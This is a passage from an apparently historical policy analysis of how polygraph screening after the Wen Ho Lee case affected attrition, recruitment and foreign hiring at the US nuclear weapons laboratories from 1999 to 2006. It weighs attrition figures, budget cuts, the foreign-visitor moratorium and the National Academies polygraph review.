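Baker and Hamilton printed more than twenty representative comments from the roundtables, and none mentions the polygraph. The comments concern inconsistent rules, fear of investigators and the decline of science at the laboratory. One participant complained that background investigations had become worse and that a Q badge was "not worth what it used to be." Another, whose colleagues were locked out of their offices, described staying on the emergency team as "hanging by a thread." In their own text, Baker and Hamilton noted strong opposition to the polygraph on philosophical and scientific grounds. They considered it well beyond the scope of their review to judge whether its security benefits outweighed the "possible national security losses in accelerating attrition," and left that question to a National Academies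 study that was then beginning.

### How overall attrition could stay the same

In December 2000 an interviewer asked Browne whether the Lee case had affected staffing. He replied, in Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff*, that Los Alamos had not seen "any appreciable change in our overall attrition rate from the past five years." He conceded that it had lost people in key fields such as computer science, but said that private-sector jobs, cuts in research money and a smaller travel budget had "just as much to do with people leaving as any security-related matters."

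Los Alamos's overall attrition rate of 4 percent seems to conflict with the exodus from computing, but the computing groups were small. The laboratory had 6,866 employees in 1998, so about 275 would leave in a year at that rate. If 14 of the 34 people in the Advanced Computing Laboratory left, that would be about 13 more than the group would normally lose, and the overall rate would rise only from 4.0 to 4.2 percent. Total departures would commonly vary by about 16 from year to year through chance alone, so a director looking only at the overall rate would not notice that the group had lost two-fifths of its members.

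The polygraph could have greatly increased attrition among the people chosen for testing without much changing the laboratories' overall rate. If all of the roughly 800 people whom Richardson chose to test had worked at the three laboratories, and the prospect of the test had doubled their attrition from 4 to 8 percent, only 32 more of the nearly 21,000 employees would have left. The combined rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Browne's statement is therefore good evidence against a mass departure from Los Alamos, but it is of almost no use for judging whether the people who faced the polygraph were more likely to leave.

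Other evidence makes a large wave of resignations among the designers unlikely. More than 300 of them had signed the petition against the polygraph. If one in ten had resigned over it, a small and closely watched profession would have lost 30 people. Browne, the scientists' societies and several members of Congress all had reasons to publicize such a loss, and reporters were looking for one. The largest number any of them gave was Hoffman's "several scientists." This record is consistent with a handful of resignations and some quiet transfers, and also with a number of early retirements that nobody connected with the polygraph.

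Two months after Browne's interview, the Foster Panel reported that departures were "up significantly at all three laboratories this year," which conflicts with the claim that overall attrition was steady (Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile, *FY 2000 Report to Congress*, 2001). Congress had appointed the panel of weapons experts, known by its chairman's name, to review the nuclear stockpile. The panel added that the laboratories were losing dedicated mid-career staff for the first time, but it did not give a rate.

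Browne may have compared all departures in 2000 with all departures in the mid-1990s, while the panel seems to have been most concerned about people who chose to leave. Layoffs and early-retirement offers accounted for many of the mid-1990s departures, so resignations could have doubled by 2000 while layoffs fell, leaving the total about the same. This explanation is only a guess, since neither published the numbers, but a rise in resignations from 2 to 4 percent would be enough to make both statements true.

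Laboratory leaders also had different messages for different audiences. In August 2000, Browne and other officials told visiting members of Congress that they were losing staff and asked for more research money (Fleck 2000, *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting*). In December, Browne described the laboratory as stable in an interview that potential recruits might read. In April 2001, he told a Senate subcommittee in a written statement that Los Alamos was having trouble keeping and recruiting qualified people, and he asked for more money (Browne 2001, *Laboratory Report*). These statements could all be true, but published attrition figures over time would be better evidence than all of them together.

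| Group | Departures | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia | 2.1%, 2.0% and 2.9%, without retirements or layoffs | 1998 | Chiles Commission |
| The same three laboratories | About 6% a year, all departures | 1993 to 1998 | Chiles Commission |
| Leading government laboratories | About 4% a year | Traditional rate | Hafner |
| Some Sandia computing groups | 11% | 2000 | Hafner |
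| Some parts of Livermore | 12% | 2000 | Hafner |
| Advanced Computing Laboratory, Los Alamos | 14 of 34, including people preparing to leave | Year to September 2000 | Hafner |
| Los Alamos computer scientists | Twice the rate of other workers | Reported July 2000 | GAO |
| National Ignition Facility, Livermore | 30 left the laboratory, 36 transferred | October 1999 to about summer 2000 | Terrell |
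| Los Alamos weapons scientists | "Several" left weapons work | 1999 | Hoffman |
| Los Alamos computing staff | Half, by one employee's estimate | About 1997 to 2000 | Baker and Hamilton |
| Los Alamos as a whole | No appreciable change in five years | To December 2000 | Route Fifty |
| All three laboratories | "Up significantly," no rate given | 2000 | Foster Panel |

### Pay, research money and travel

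The technology boom is the best-supported explanation for the losses in computing. According to Hafner, a senior scientist earning $90,000 at a government laboratory could get 50 percent more, plus stock options, from a private company. The laboratories needed weeks or months to match an offer. Technology companies had also begun to open near Livermore, and Beckman could double his prospects without moving to California because his new employer was in the Santa Fe area.

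Money was rarely the only reason scientists left. Beckman said that he had not minded earning 30 percent less than he could have elsewhere, because he had once thought he had the best job in the world. "But you can only put up with so much," he added. Dave Rakestraw, one of the six who left Sandia, said that the Lee prosecution had affected people there and at the other laboratories, but he also mentioned constant competition for funds and the chance of getting rich at a start-up. For years, scientists had accepted lower pay in exchange for interesting work, job security and a sense of public service. When the work became less pleasant, the same gap in pay may have been enough to make them leave. If so, attributing a particular resignation to either pay or the security crackdown is somewhat artificial, since the scientist might have stayed if either had been different.

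None of the departing scientists Hafner quoted mentioned the polygraph. They were mostly computer scientists and engineers, and many may not have held posts that required it.

NASA's Ames Research Center, in Silicon Valley, provides a rough comparison. It did not design nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department's polygraph order did not apply there, but it still lost several high-level engineers to start-ups, some of whom became millionaires. So the start-up boom could draw talented people out of government laboratories even where the polygraph and the FBI were not factors. Hafner gave no attrition rate for Ames, however, so its losses cannot be used to estimate how many departures from the weapons laboratories were due to security. Ames was also closer to the start-ups than Los Alamos was, so the boom probably had a stronger effect there.

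A comparison of the three weapons laboratories weakly suggests that the polygraph was not the main cause of the departures. The polygraph order covered all three, and all three were competing with the same technology companies, so their losses would probably have been more alike if the polygraph had been the main cause. Only Los Alamos had the Lee case, the fire and the missing hard drives, and its Advanced Computing Laboratory had the worst losses, at 41 percent against 11 or 12 percent in the computing groups that Hafner mentioned elsewhere. However, the 41 percent describes one small group and includes people who had not yet left. The missing hard drives can't explain all of the difference either, because Beckman and his four colleagues had left before anyone noticed that the drives were gone.

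Congress had meanwhile made the work less attractive. For fiscal year 2000, it lowered the limit on what the laboratories could spend on research projects of their own choosing from 6 percent of their budgets to 4 percent. Los Alamos used this money for basic research that attracted young scientists, many of whom later moved into weapons work. William Press, the laboratory's deputy director, called basic research "the hook." He thought the cut was part of a larger problem, since Los Alamos spent just 7.4 percent of its budget on basic research of any kind.

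The number of postdoctoral researchers at Los Alamos paid from this fund fell by 38 percent in fiscal 2000. Browne blamed both the cut to the fund and a shortage of qualified applicants, whom he assumed bad publicity had discouraged. The effects of the two causes are hard to separate, even in this case, which has a count and an obvious link to the budget.

Travel limits were a smaller grievance, but scientists need conferences to keep up with their fields and to remain employable outside the laboratory. Senator Pete Domenici (2000), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001*, called the restrictions "punitive" and listed them with security problems and research cuts as reasons the laboratories had difficulty keeping scientists. At the August meeting with members of Congress, Sandia's vice president, Joan Woodard, said that the polygraph, spy scandals, travel restrictions and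 micromanagement by the department had together significantly damaged morale, but she did not attribute a specific number of departures to the polygraph. Sandia was also hiring far fewer people that year because of its budget, so even ordinary departures would have left colleagues with more work.

Retirement was the other large competing cause of departures, especially among weapons designers. *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* (Fialka) reported that half of the Los Alamos designers with experience in both design and nuclear testing were in their mid-fifties and likely to retire within four years. Tauscher had reported that these designers said they would rather retire early than take a polygraph. Early retirement is the most plausible way the polygraph could have had a substantial effect without appearing in the statistics, because the laboratory would have recorded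 each case as an ordinary retirement.

### What later statistics can and cannot settle

Congress widened the polygraph requirement in October 2000, but it also restored the laboratories' discretionary research money for fiscal 2001, and the technology boom collapsed. These changes could have provided a useful test of why scientists had left. If pay and research money had driven the earlier departures, attrition should have fallen in 2001. If the polygraph had mattered more, attrition should have stayed high or risen among the people covered by the wider requirement.

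The best later turnover data come from GAO's 2005 audit, which covers employees with critical skills at eight nuclear weapons sites. Their turnover, including retirements, averaged 3.92 percent for fiscal years 2000 through 2003. Sandia lost 438 of these employees over the four years and hired 866. The low average is evidence against any prediction that a wider polygraph requirement would cause a lasting exodus from the weapons complex.

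GAO's figures provide little information about departures during the crisis itself. Los Alamos, the laboratory with the worst troubles, had no usable figures for fiscal 2000 or 2001, when those troubles occurred, and Livermore had none for 2000. A four-year average would in any case hide a jump in one year followed by a fall in the next. GAO's definition of a critically skilled worker also differs from the populations that the Chiles Commission counted, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into a continuous series from before 1999 to after it.

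Neither series isolates the effect of the polygraph, because both report turnover by site and neither compares employees who had to take the test with similar employees who did not. The laboratories must have known which employees had to take it, since they had to schedule the tests, and their payroll offices knew who had left. No results from matching the two lists appear in the public record.

Exit interviews might have helped explain why people left, although employees who want a good reference may not give their real reasons. In May 2024, GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration still did not collect information from exit surveys by the contractors that run its laboratories and plants, which together employ about 55,000 people.

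## Applications and hiring at the laboratories, 1999 to 2001

The best-documented loss of recruits in these years was among foreign scientists applying for postdoctoral posts at Los Alamos. The polygraph was probably not the main reason, because the Energy Department intended it for people with access to secrets, and nearly all foreign citizens at Los Alamos did only unclassified research. Hiring also fell sharply at Sandia in 2000, but Sandia was short of money that year.

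### The moratorium on foreign scientists

The October 1999 defense authorization act that required polygraphs also closed the three weapons laboratories to most new scientists from "sensitive" countries. A 1998 Los Alamos list of these countries included China, India, Israel, Russia and Taiwan, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Bill Introduced to Prohibit Visits by Some Scientists to Three DOE Labs* (1999). From November 4, 1999, the energy secretary could admit citizens of sensitive countries only to areas open to the general public, under the law reprinted in the US Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive* (2012).

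The ban exempted people already working at the laboratories if they had undergone a check of FBI and intelligence records. The secretary could also waive it for individuals, but had to justify each waiver in a classified report to Congress. The ban was due to end on October 12, 2000, after Richardson certified to Congress that the visitor programs met counterintelligence requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000).

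Los Alamos lost some recruits who wanted to come. Joe Thompson, a physicist there whose research was unclassified, had to withdraw an offer to a top postdoctoral candidate he had been trying to recruit for almost a year. Other scientists became less willing to hire postdocs from certain countries because they did not know how those recruits would fare after the ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*. Klaus Lackner, an acting associate director, expected the laboratory to fill the posts anyway, but perhaps with weaker scientists. If he was right, the number of hires would not have reflected the loss in quality.

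### Postdoctoral applications to Los Alamos

Los Alamos had depended heavily on foreign applicants. Wilhelmy (1999) presented the figures that June in *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, on behalf of the laboratory's Fellows, 72 senior scientists and engineers who opposed new restrictions. Between December 1997 and February 1999, 340 people applied for postdoctoral appointments. Of these, 53 percent were foreign, and 41 percent of the foreign applicants came from sensitive countries. One advertisement for a postdoc in nuclear materials, a subject central to the laboratory's mission, drew 24 applicants, none of them American.

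Refused offers were the first sign of trouble. In February 1999 Los Alamos chose five people, all foreign, for its coveted Los Alamos Fellowships. Three declined, one each from Russia, China and India, and the top two told their sponsors they did so because of the situation at the laboratory. Wilhelmy reported this two months before Richardson proposed to polygraph laboratory staff, so that proposal cannot have been the cause.

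Later in 1999 the physicist David Pines, who had come to Los Alamos to join a new research institute, reported a 60 percent drop in the number of top researchers accepting its postdoctoral fellowships. He did not explain how he got this figure. He may have been referring to the same five fellowships, since two acceptances instead of the expected five would be a 60 percent drop. If this guess is correct, the figure reflects the decisions of three people.

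Applications seem to have held up longer than acceptances. In December 1999, Browne told Physics Today that applications from Chinese and Indian postdocs had "dropped off precipitously" in the previous few months. The drop surprised him because he had seen no dramatic change earlier in the year, and he said it might be a statistical fluctuation. He also said that none of that month's winners of three prestigious fellowships came from a sensitive country. This is weaker evidence of deterrence, because a winner from one of those countries would have needed a waiver to enter the laboratory.

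The timing of the drop in applications fits the moratorium better than it fits the first news of the Lee case, which broke in March. But Congress passed the moratorium and the polygraph requirement on the same day, so the timing cannot show which of the two caused the drop. Whom each measure affected is more useful evidence. The moratorium barred exactly the people whose applications Browne saw falling, while the polygraph requirement did not apply to the unclassified work they would have done.

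In January 2000, Allen Hartford, who directed science and technology programs at Los Alamos, told Daukantas that the moratorium had had little effect on quarterly postdoc hiring. But only three of the 56 applicants in December were foreign. At the earlier rate, about 30 would have been, and the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The moratorium may have blocked few hires that quarter because hardly any foreigners were still applying.

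| Applicants for postdoctoral posts | Average per quarter, December 1997 to February 1999 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| From sensitive countries | 15 | 3 at most |
| From other foreign countries | 21 | 3 at most |
| American | 32 | 53 |
| Total | 68 | 56 |

The averages in the table come from dividing Wilhelmy's totals by the five quarters they cover. If the two sets of figures are comparable, applications from countries such as Britain and Germany almost stopped too, although the ban did not cover them. Scientists from those countries may have thought it did, or disliked what they had heard about the laboratory. American applications would also have risen by two-thirds during months of terrible publicity, which is hard to believe. The laboratory may have counted differently in December, perhaps by leaving out foreign candidates it could not hire. The fall in foreign applications was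 probably real, since Browne described it too, but he may have been relying on the same December figures. The drop could have been much smaller than from 36 to 3.

Applications to Los Alamos would have fallen even if young scientists abroad had been as keen as ever, because some established scientists stopped recruiting them or discouraged them from applying. According to Wilhelmy, several of the laboratory's best mentors had stopped recruiting foreign postdocs because the future was so uncertain. Pines discouraged a young Chinese scientist with an outstanding publication record from entering the fellowship competition because he thought the laboratory would monitor the newcomer's every move.

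The cause of even a single loss is difficult to determine. Browne told Physics Today about a young Russian engineer who studied turbulence in soap films and left for the University of New Mexico. The laboratory had wanted to keep him permanently, but he said openly that the atmosphere was wrong for him. Wilhelmy describes a Russian postdoc, almost certainly the same man, whom the laboratory did not hire because of restrictions on using its funds for foreign nationals. The atmosphere and the funding rule may both have mattered, but a survey that allowed only one reason for leaving would have missed one of them.

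### Suspicion of Asian Americans and the boycott

Asian American employees also came under suspicion, although many were U.S. citizens or permanent residents and the moratorium did not bar citizens. In spring 1999, two of them gave Richardson a list of incidents that colleagues had reported. Someone had wondered aloud whether an Asian American employee had got rich by selling secrets, and a manager had implied that ethnicity would affect a person's career. Richardson considered the reports generally true, although nobody had verified every detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say*. Sandia's own newspaper later acknowledged "clear indications of racial profiling in security briefings" during this period (Sandia Lab News, 2021).

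In March 2000 a California-based group, Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education, called on Asian American scientists to boycott jobs at the federal laboratories. The Association for Asian American Studies made a similar call in late May. Both were protesting the treatment of Lee, who was in solitary confinement awaiting trial, according to Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian*. Ling-chi Wang, the Berkeley professor who launched the boycott, later said the laboratories' three basic problems were racial profiling, unequal pay, and discrimination in recruitment, promotion and access to the best research projects. He did not include the polygraph. Scharfenberg's *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence* (2002) reported that the boycott was still in force in June 2002.

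A successful boycott could have done serious harm, because Asians and Asian Americans earned more than a quarter of the doctorates in science and technology at American universities. Richard Mah, an associate director at Los Alamos, said in March 2002 that the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans, but CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*, which reported his statement, gives no figures. The laboratories were then offering to change their hiring and promotion practices in return for an end to the boycott, so managers had a reason to emphasize its effect.

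Some evidence suggests that applications fell before anyone organized a boycott. Manuel García, a Livermore physicist who was campaigning for Lee's release, told Democracy Now! in June 2000 that Asians had already decided the laboratories "were the plague for them" and stopped applying. He thought he was right about the numbers but did not give any. A month later, Morgan wrote that The New York Times had documented that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying for and accepting jobs at Los Alamos. She did not repeat the figures or say how much of the decline came before March.

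The historian Iris Chang called the "unofficial boycott" a success and wrote that in February 2000 no Chinese graduate students from universities in China, Taiwan or the United States applied for the top postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos. Before the Lee affair, she wrote, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese.

The first part is believable for citizens of China and Taiwan. Foreign applications had nearly disappeared by December, and the ban meant that these students could not take up a fellowship without a waiver. But the ban also gave them a reason not to apply that was unrelated to a boycott, and the first formal boycott call came only in March. An informal campaign may have begun earlier, though its effect would be impossible to distinguish from that of the ban. There is no comparable evidence for Chinese Americans, because the published application counts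 record citizenship and not ancestry.

Chang's figure for earlier years looks too high. Wilhelmy reported that only 20 percent of the people selected for the most prestigious postdoctoral posts came from sensitive countries, which included China, Taiwan, India and Russia. If finalists resembled the people selected, at most two in ten would have been citizens of China or Taiwan. The other three ethnic Chinese finalists in Chang's figure would have had to be Americans or come from countries not on the list. That could have happened in a particular year but seems unlikely to have been usual.

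Staff numbers are also inconclusive. Scharfenberg cites government figures showing that minority employees rose from 18 percent of Livermore's staff in 1995 to 19 percent in 2000, with a slight increase among Asian Americans. Most of those years came before the Lee case. Livermore also had thousands of employees, so even a complete halt in Asian American recruitment would have taken several years to change the percentage much.

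### Sandia's lost year of hiring

On August 24, 2000, the House Commerce Committee held a forum in Albuquerque, where laboratory leaders told visiting members of Congress about their trouble finding staff. Joan Woodard, Sandia's vice president, said that Sandia had hired fewer than 100 people that year, compared with more than 400 the year before. According to Fleck, she blamed the budget. She also listed mandatory polygraphs for some workers, among other grievances, as part of the environment in which Sandia had to recruit, but she did not attribute the drop in hiring to the polygraph.

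Sandia's internal accounts support the budget explanation. The laboratory had about $50 million less than planned, and managers spent much of 2000 trying to avoid staff cuts, according to Sandia Lab News' *Nuclear weapons SBU supports aggressive hiring to replace essential people*. The weapons program was losing about 250 people a year, and Sandia let its workforce shrink by not replacing those who left. "Last year we didn't hire," said Tom Hunter, the senior vice president in charge of the program. Los Alamos was subject to the same polygraph rule, but Browne told Route Fifty in December 2000 that staffing there had not fallen significantly and that the laboratory was still recruiting.

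Sandia's hiring plans recovered when its budget did. In September 2000, two weeks after the forum, managers announced plans to hire more than 500 people in the next fiscal year and more than 2,000 by 2005. Sandia Lab News' *Early and often* reports that Woodard named two main obstacles, the competitive job market and the late federal budget. Sandia usually made most of its offers in April, but the best students were choosing jobs the previous autumn. The article does not mention polygraphs. Woodard may have raised them in Albuquerque partly because members of Congress, unlike Sandia's recruiters, could change the requirement.

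Congress instead widened the requirement that October, against the department's wishes (Pincus 2000, *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded*). In early 2001 Hunter was still telling managers to hire aggressively, and he had money for 60 to 80 more people than the year before. GAO's later count of Sandia's hires shows that the laboratory could still recruit under the wider rule.

Despite that count, the polygraph may have deterred some candidates, because Sandia could have hired its second choice whenever its first choice refused the test. The share of offers accepted would be a better measure, but Sandia's figures are not in the public record.

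Congress also made Sandia less appealing to recruits by cutting its discretionary research money. In *A tough year for Sandia* (Frazier and Murphy, 2000), Woodard said that when the laboratory drafted a recruiting brochure, its research and engineering staff named "the work" as the main attraction. Robinson, the laboratory's president, added that people came for the freedom to pursue a big idea, and that the cut was especially harmful for that reason. A recruit who cared most about freedom might have disliked both the cut and the polygraph, but only the cut affected research that required no access to secrets.

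### Americans who might have faced the test

Comparing American and foreign applicants to Los Alamos gives a rough check on the polygraph's effect. Many Americans began in unclassified research but could later move into weapons work, and could then have been required to take the test. If the polygraph had been the main deterrent, applications from Americans should have fallen more steeply than those from foreigners. In December 1999 there were 53 American applicants and three foreign ones. These figures cover a single quarter with a doubtful baseline, and many of the Americans may never have considered a job that required a polygraph, but there is no evidence here that the test was keeping Americans away.

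The polygraph could have influenced some foreign scientists indirectly, because a postdoc might become a citizen, obtain a clearance and face the test years later. Siegfried Hecker, Browne's predecessor as director, was a naturalized citizen. A young scientist who hoped for that kind of career had some reason to care about the polygraph in 1999, but the ban on entering the laboratory was a more pressing problem.

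For Asian American citizens, the causes are much harder to separate. They were eligible for clearances, so they could face the polygraph as well as suspicion from colleagues. García said Silicon Valley's appeal included a booming job market and the absence of polygraphs and "guards with guns at the gate." Someone who expected investigators to interpret an ambiguous result less generously because of a Chinese surname would have had more to fear from the test than a white colleague, so ending either the profiling or the polygraph might have persuaded some people to apply. Surveys after 2018 asked Chinese-origin scientists about fears of investigation, but nobody seems to have systematically surveyed potential laboratory recruits about them in 2000.

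In the clearest case of a laboratory losing a new employee because of vetting, a worker at Livermore waited 13 months for a clearance and then left for Netscape, the web browser company. The worker was one of five that Douglass Post, who led about 100 weapons scientists there, had recently lost. Post told Daukantas that cuts in funding for clearances had left some recruits waiting months to begin classified work.

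## Expansion, scientific review and retreat, October 2000 to 2006

In October 2000 Congress took away most of the Energy Department's freedom to choose whom it would polygraph. Richardson's 1999 rule had listed eight categories of eligible posts, but he planned to test only about 800 of the people in them. The new law made testing compulsory in all eight and added a large group who worked with intelligence. Six years later the department ended routine screening for nearly everyone, after a scientific review, two proposed rules and steady pressure from New Mexico's senators. Throughout, officials and senators had almost no data to settle their arguments about whether the tests would make it harder for the laboratories to recruit and keep good scientists.

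### The October 2000 statute

Section 3135 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001 extended polygraph testing to everyone in programs that use Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is highly classified intelligence such as intercepted communications. It also extended the tests to applicants and to people on loan from other agencies.

Domenici's office put the number of additional people at 5,000. Aftergood traced this to an informal estimate by General John Gordon, who headed the National Nuclear Security Administration. Widener (2000), in *New polygraph law may mean tests for thousands of lab employees*, gave 6,000 to 7,000. Pincus used 5,000 but thought the 1999 law already covered 15,000 people, slightly more than Widener thought, so both arrived at a total of about 20,000.

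According to Pincus, the State Department did not polygraph employees who had the same access to intelligence, and the Pentagon did not polygraph most of its own. A physicist who disliked the test could do intelligence work elsewhere in the government without taking it.

Both New Mexico senators objected, but they had little chance to stop the expansion. The House and Senate had each approved the bill without it, and the conference committee that reconciled the two versions added it. Senators could then only accept or reject the whole bill. Pete Domenici called himself "dismayed" but voted for the bill, which passed the Senate 90 to 3. The bill also paid for laser programs and other military work in his state (Domenici, 2000, *Congress Completes Defense Authorization Bill with Support for Airborne Laser, Directed Energy*).

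The reasons for the expansion are harder to establish because there was little public debate. Zelicoff (2000) wrote to Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, chairman of the intelligence committee, that the provision had come from Shelby's office, and that Gordon, Domenici's staff and Sandia's senior managers all understood this. *New lie detector order at nuclear labs will hurt security, critic charges* (Spohn, 2000) reported that Aftergood thought Congress was reacting to the department's decision to apply the 1999 law to as few people as it could. Curran, the department's head of counterintelligence, told Widener, "This is a punishment to DOE." All three men opposed the expansion, so their explanations may be unfair to its supporters.

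The law allowed the energy secretary to waive the test for an individual, but only for 120 days and only after sending the criteria for waivers to House and Senate committees. *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000), from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service FYI, reported that those criteria could not include "the need to maintain the scientific vitality of the laboratory." Congress had evidently heard the argument that polygraphs would weaken the laboratories and barred the secretary from granting waivers on that basis. President Clinton complained that this restriction directed the secretary "not to do his job," but he signed the bill on the understanding that it could not override the secretary's national security duties.

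### A requirement the department could not carry out

Most of the 20,000 faced a long wait for the test. By November 2000 the department had tested just under 1,500 people, none of whom had failed. Curran told Widener that the department had about a dozen examiners, who could give about 1,000 tests a year, and that Congress had provided no new money. At that pace, testing everyone once would have taken almost twenty years. The department's rule called for a retest every five years, which would have required about 4,000 tests a year.

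The 1999 law required more than 3,000 new guards and drivers to take the test before they could start work, and a senior official told Pincus that this had delayed the testing of scientists. Anyone who left a laboratory over section 3135 in its first year was therefore probably reacting to the prospect of a test. That prospect can be reason enough to leave, particularly for someone with another offer, but the size of the covered population is a poor guide to how many scientists had been tested.

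Aftergood, who opposed the law, still expected it to drive away top scientists and deter the young recruits needed to replace an aging weapons staff. Zelicoff told Shelby that an exodus had already begun and that every laboratory director would confirm that recruiting had become harder since the 1999 program, but he gave no numbers. He also cited a Sandia vice president who had reported that staff saw polygraph testing as the most destructive of the new security measures. This is useful evidence of opinion at Sandia, although it came through a determined critic.

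In July 2001, Domenici (2001), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, blamed polygraph tests for much of the decline in morale at the laboratories. He said employees did not raise the same objections to drug tests, which many of them already had to take. Jeff Bingaman, the other New Mexico senator, said the laboratory directors had told him of "deep concerns about recruitment and retention". He said he was certain the polygraph contributed, but that link was his own judgment. According to FYI, Maureen McCarthy, chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration, had given a different list of troubles the previous autumn: security problems, the fire at Los Alamos, new rules on information, uncertain budgets and a decade of confusion about the laboratories' mission.

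The two senators were introducing a bill to replace the program. Domenici argued that the existing categories covered people with no relevant knowledge, including some who could enter nuclear facilities but never handled material alone. Congress adopted a version of the proposal in December 2001 as section 3152 of the next defense authorization act. Congress told the department to design a new polygraph program that took account of a National Academies study then under way, and to propose a rule within six months of the study's publication. The old mandates would lapse once the new program was fully in place. But Congress also defined the program's purpose as minimizing the chance that classified information would be disclosed, and the department later relied on that wording to defend the tests.

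### The Hamre commission

In October 2000 Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, to lead the Commission on Science and Security, which reviewed security in general. Its 19 members came from science, defense, intelligence, law enforcement and universities. The commission was the first outside review panel to report, delivering its findings to Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, in May 2002.

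The Commission on Science and Security concluded that cooperation between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged." The two groups agreed on more than they realized. The commission's members met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant and no security officer who wanted to cut scientists off from outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about which secrets to protect, how much, and by what means.

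Hamre described the mutual suspicion between scientists and security officers in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Security officers believed that scientists did not take the threat seriously and needed detailed rules. Scientists believed that security officers did not understand research and cared more about proving compliance than about keeping secrets. Hamre thought the government should deny clearances to scientists who could not be trusted and rely on the judgment of those it cleared, checking it from time to time.

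The commission wanted the department to use polygraphs mainly for investigations and only "sparingly" for screening, as the Defense Department did. Hamre also warned that excluding scientists from security decisions could drive top talent away from national security projects, and even from unclassified laboratories. He did not estimate how many people had left or might leave. His account of the distrust still deserves some weight, because he had seen the laboratories himself and his background made him an unlikely opponent of security measures.

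### What the National Academies concluded

The department had commissioned the Academies' study in November 2000, and Bingaman had pressed for it. A committee under Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, examined whether polygraph tests can distinguish lies from truth, especially in security screening. The Academies released the report in October 2002 and published it as a book in 2003. The committee had 57 studies to work with. According to the Department of Energy's *Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003), all but four dealt with specific incidents, and the four on screening were flawed.

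The National Research Council concluded that screening gave the department "an unacceptable choice" between wrongly accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. The Sandia scientists had made both points in 1999. Fienberg's committee added calculations of how the balance between the two errors changes with the threshold, the minimum reaction that the examiner counts as a failure.

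The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will react more strongly than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, about 16 percent of the innocent employees would also fail.

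| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other employees | About 1,600 | About 8,390 | 9,990 |

For each spy who fails the test, about 200 innocent people also fail. The same test would do far better in a criminal investigation, but only because guilty suspects are much more common than spies. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, about 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones would fail, so 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty.

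The National Research Council warned readers not to take these illustrative numbers literally. The committee thought a real screening test was very unlikely to reach an index of 0.90, so in practice the choice would be even worse. McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, later told the Senate that the department's actual rate of positive results was far below 16 percent. The committee had already accepted that the department failed few people, but it took this as a sign of a lenient threshold that would miss most serious offenders. The committee's interpretation supports the Sandia group's suspicion that a test with so few positive results would catch few spies.

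### The costs the committee named

Fienberg's committee said screening could lower morale and productivity and "deter people with scarce and highly valuable skills" from working in national security organizations or staying there, but it did not measure the effect of polygraphs on staffing. It described three ways this might happen. An agency might stall or end the careers of loyal people who failed. Others might resign, or never apply, because they feared a false positive. Those who stayed might work less well if they knew that a routine test could put them under suspicion.

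The committee described these effects only as possible, and it acknowledged that existing knowledge was insufficient to quantify some of the drawbacks and benefits. It drew on experiments and field studies to judge the polygraph's accuracy, but relied on reasoning for its remarks on recruitment and retention. The report therefore strongly supports the scientists' technical objection but offers only weak evidence that many of them acted on it.

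The benefits of screening had not been measured well either. The committee found no direct scientific evidence that screening deters spies, and its members disagreed about whether it does. They had heard many stories of people confessing during polygraph examinations, but there was no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inactive one they believe is working.

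The Energy Department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had faced the same problem. In the 1940s, it began to polygraph workers at its Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, and at one point it regularly screened well over 5,000 people. Fienberg described the program at a September 2003 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). The commission ended the program in 1953 after complaints and a critical review by scientists who were generally friendly to the polygraph. At the same hearing, Bingaman quoted the commission's finding that false positives harmed "employee morale, personnel recruitment, lab and public relations." Neither man said how many recruits the commission had lost. Still, a weapons agency with no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem considered it serious enough to help justify ending screening.

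### The 2003 proposal to change nothing

On April 14, 2003, the Department of Energy proposed to keep its polygraph rule unchanged, with all eight categories. It accepted that the test was "far from perfect" but argued that it would still identify some people who should not see secrets. In the department's view, the Academies had weighed harms against benefits using their own values, whereas Congress had already decided that the disclosure of secrets was the most important harm. The department therefore put detection and deterrence ahead of avoiding harm from wrong results. The United States had also just invaded Iraq, and officials did not want to appear to be relaxing controls on nuclear weapons information.

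This reasoning let the department set aside the staffing question. Officials acknowledged that the Academies' committee had considered the potential loss of skilled people. They argued that secrecy mattered more, without claiming that the loss would be small. They took this priority from the 2001 statute, which Domenici and Bingaman had promoted to shrink the program.

The public comments were mostly hostile, and some managers at the weapons laboratories wrote that they worried about morale and recruitment. Abraham asked his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, to review the policy. McSlarrow consulted the three laboratory directors, most often Paul Robinson, the Sandia president who had asked his senior scientists to study the polygraph in 1999.

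### McSlarrow's reversal

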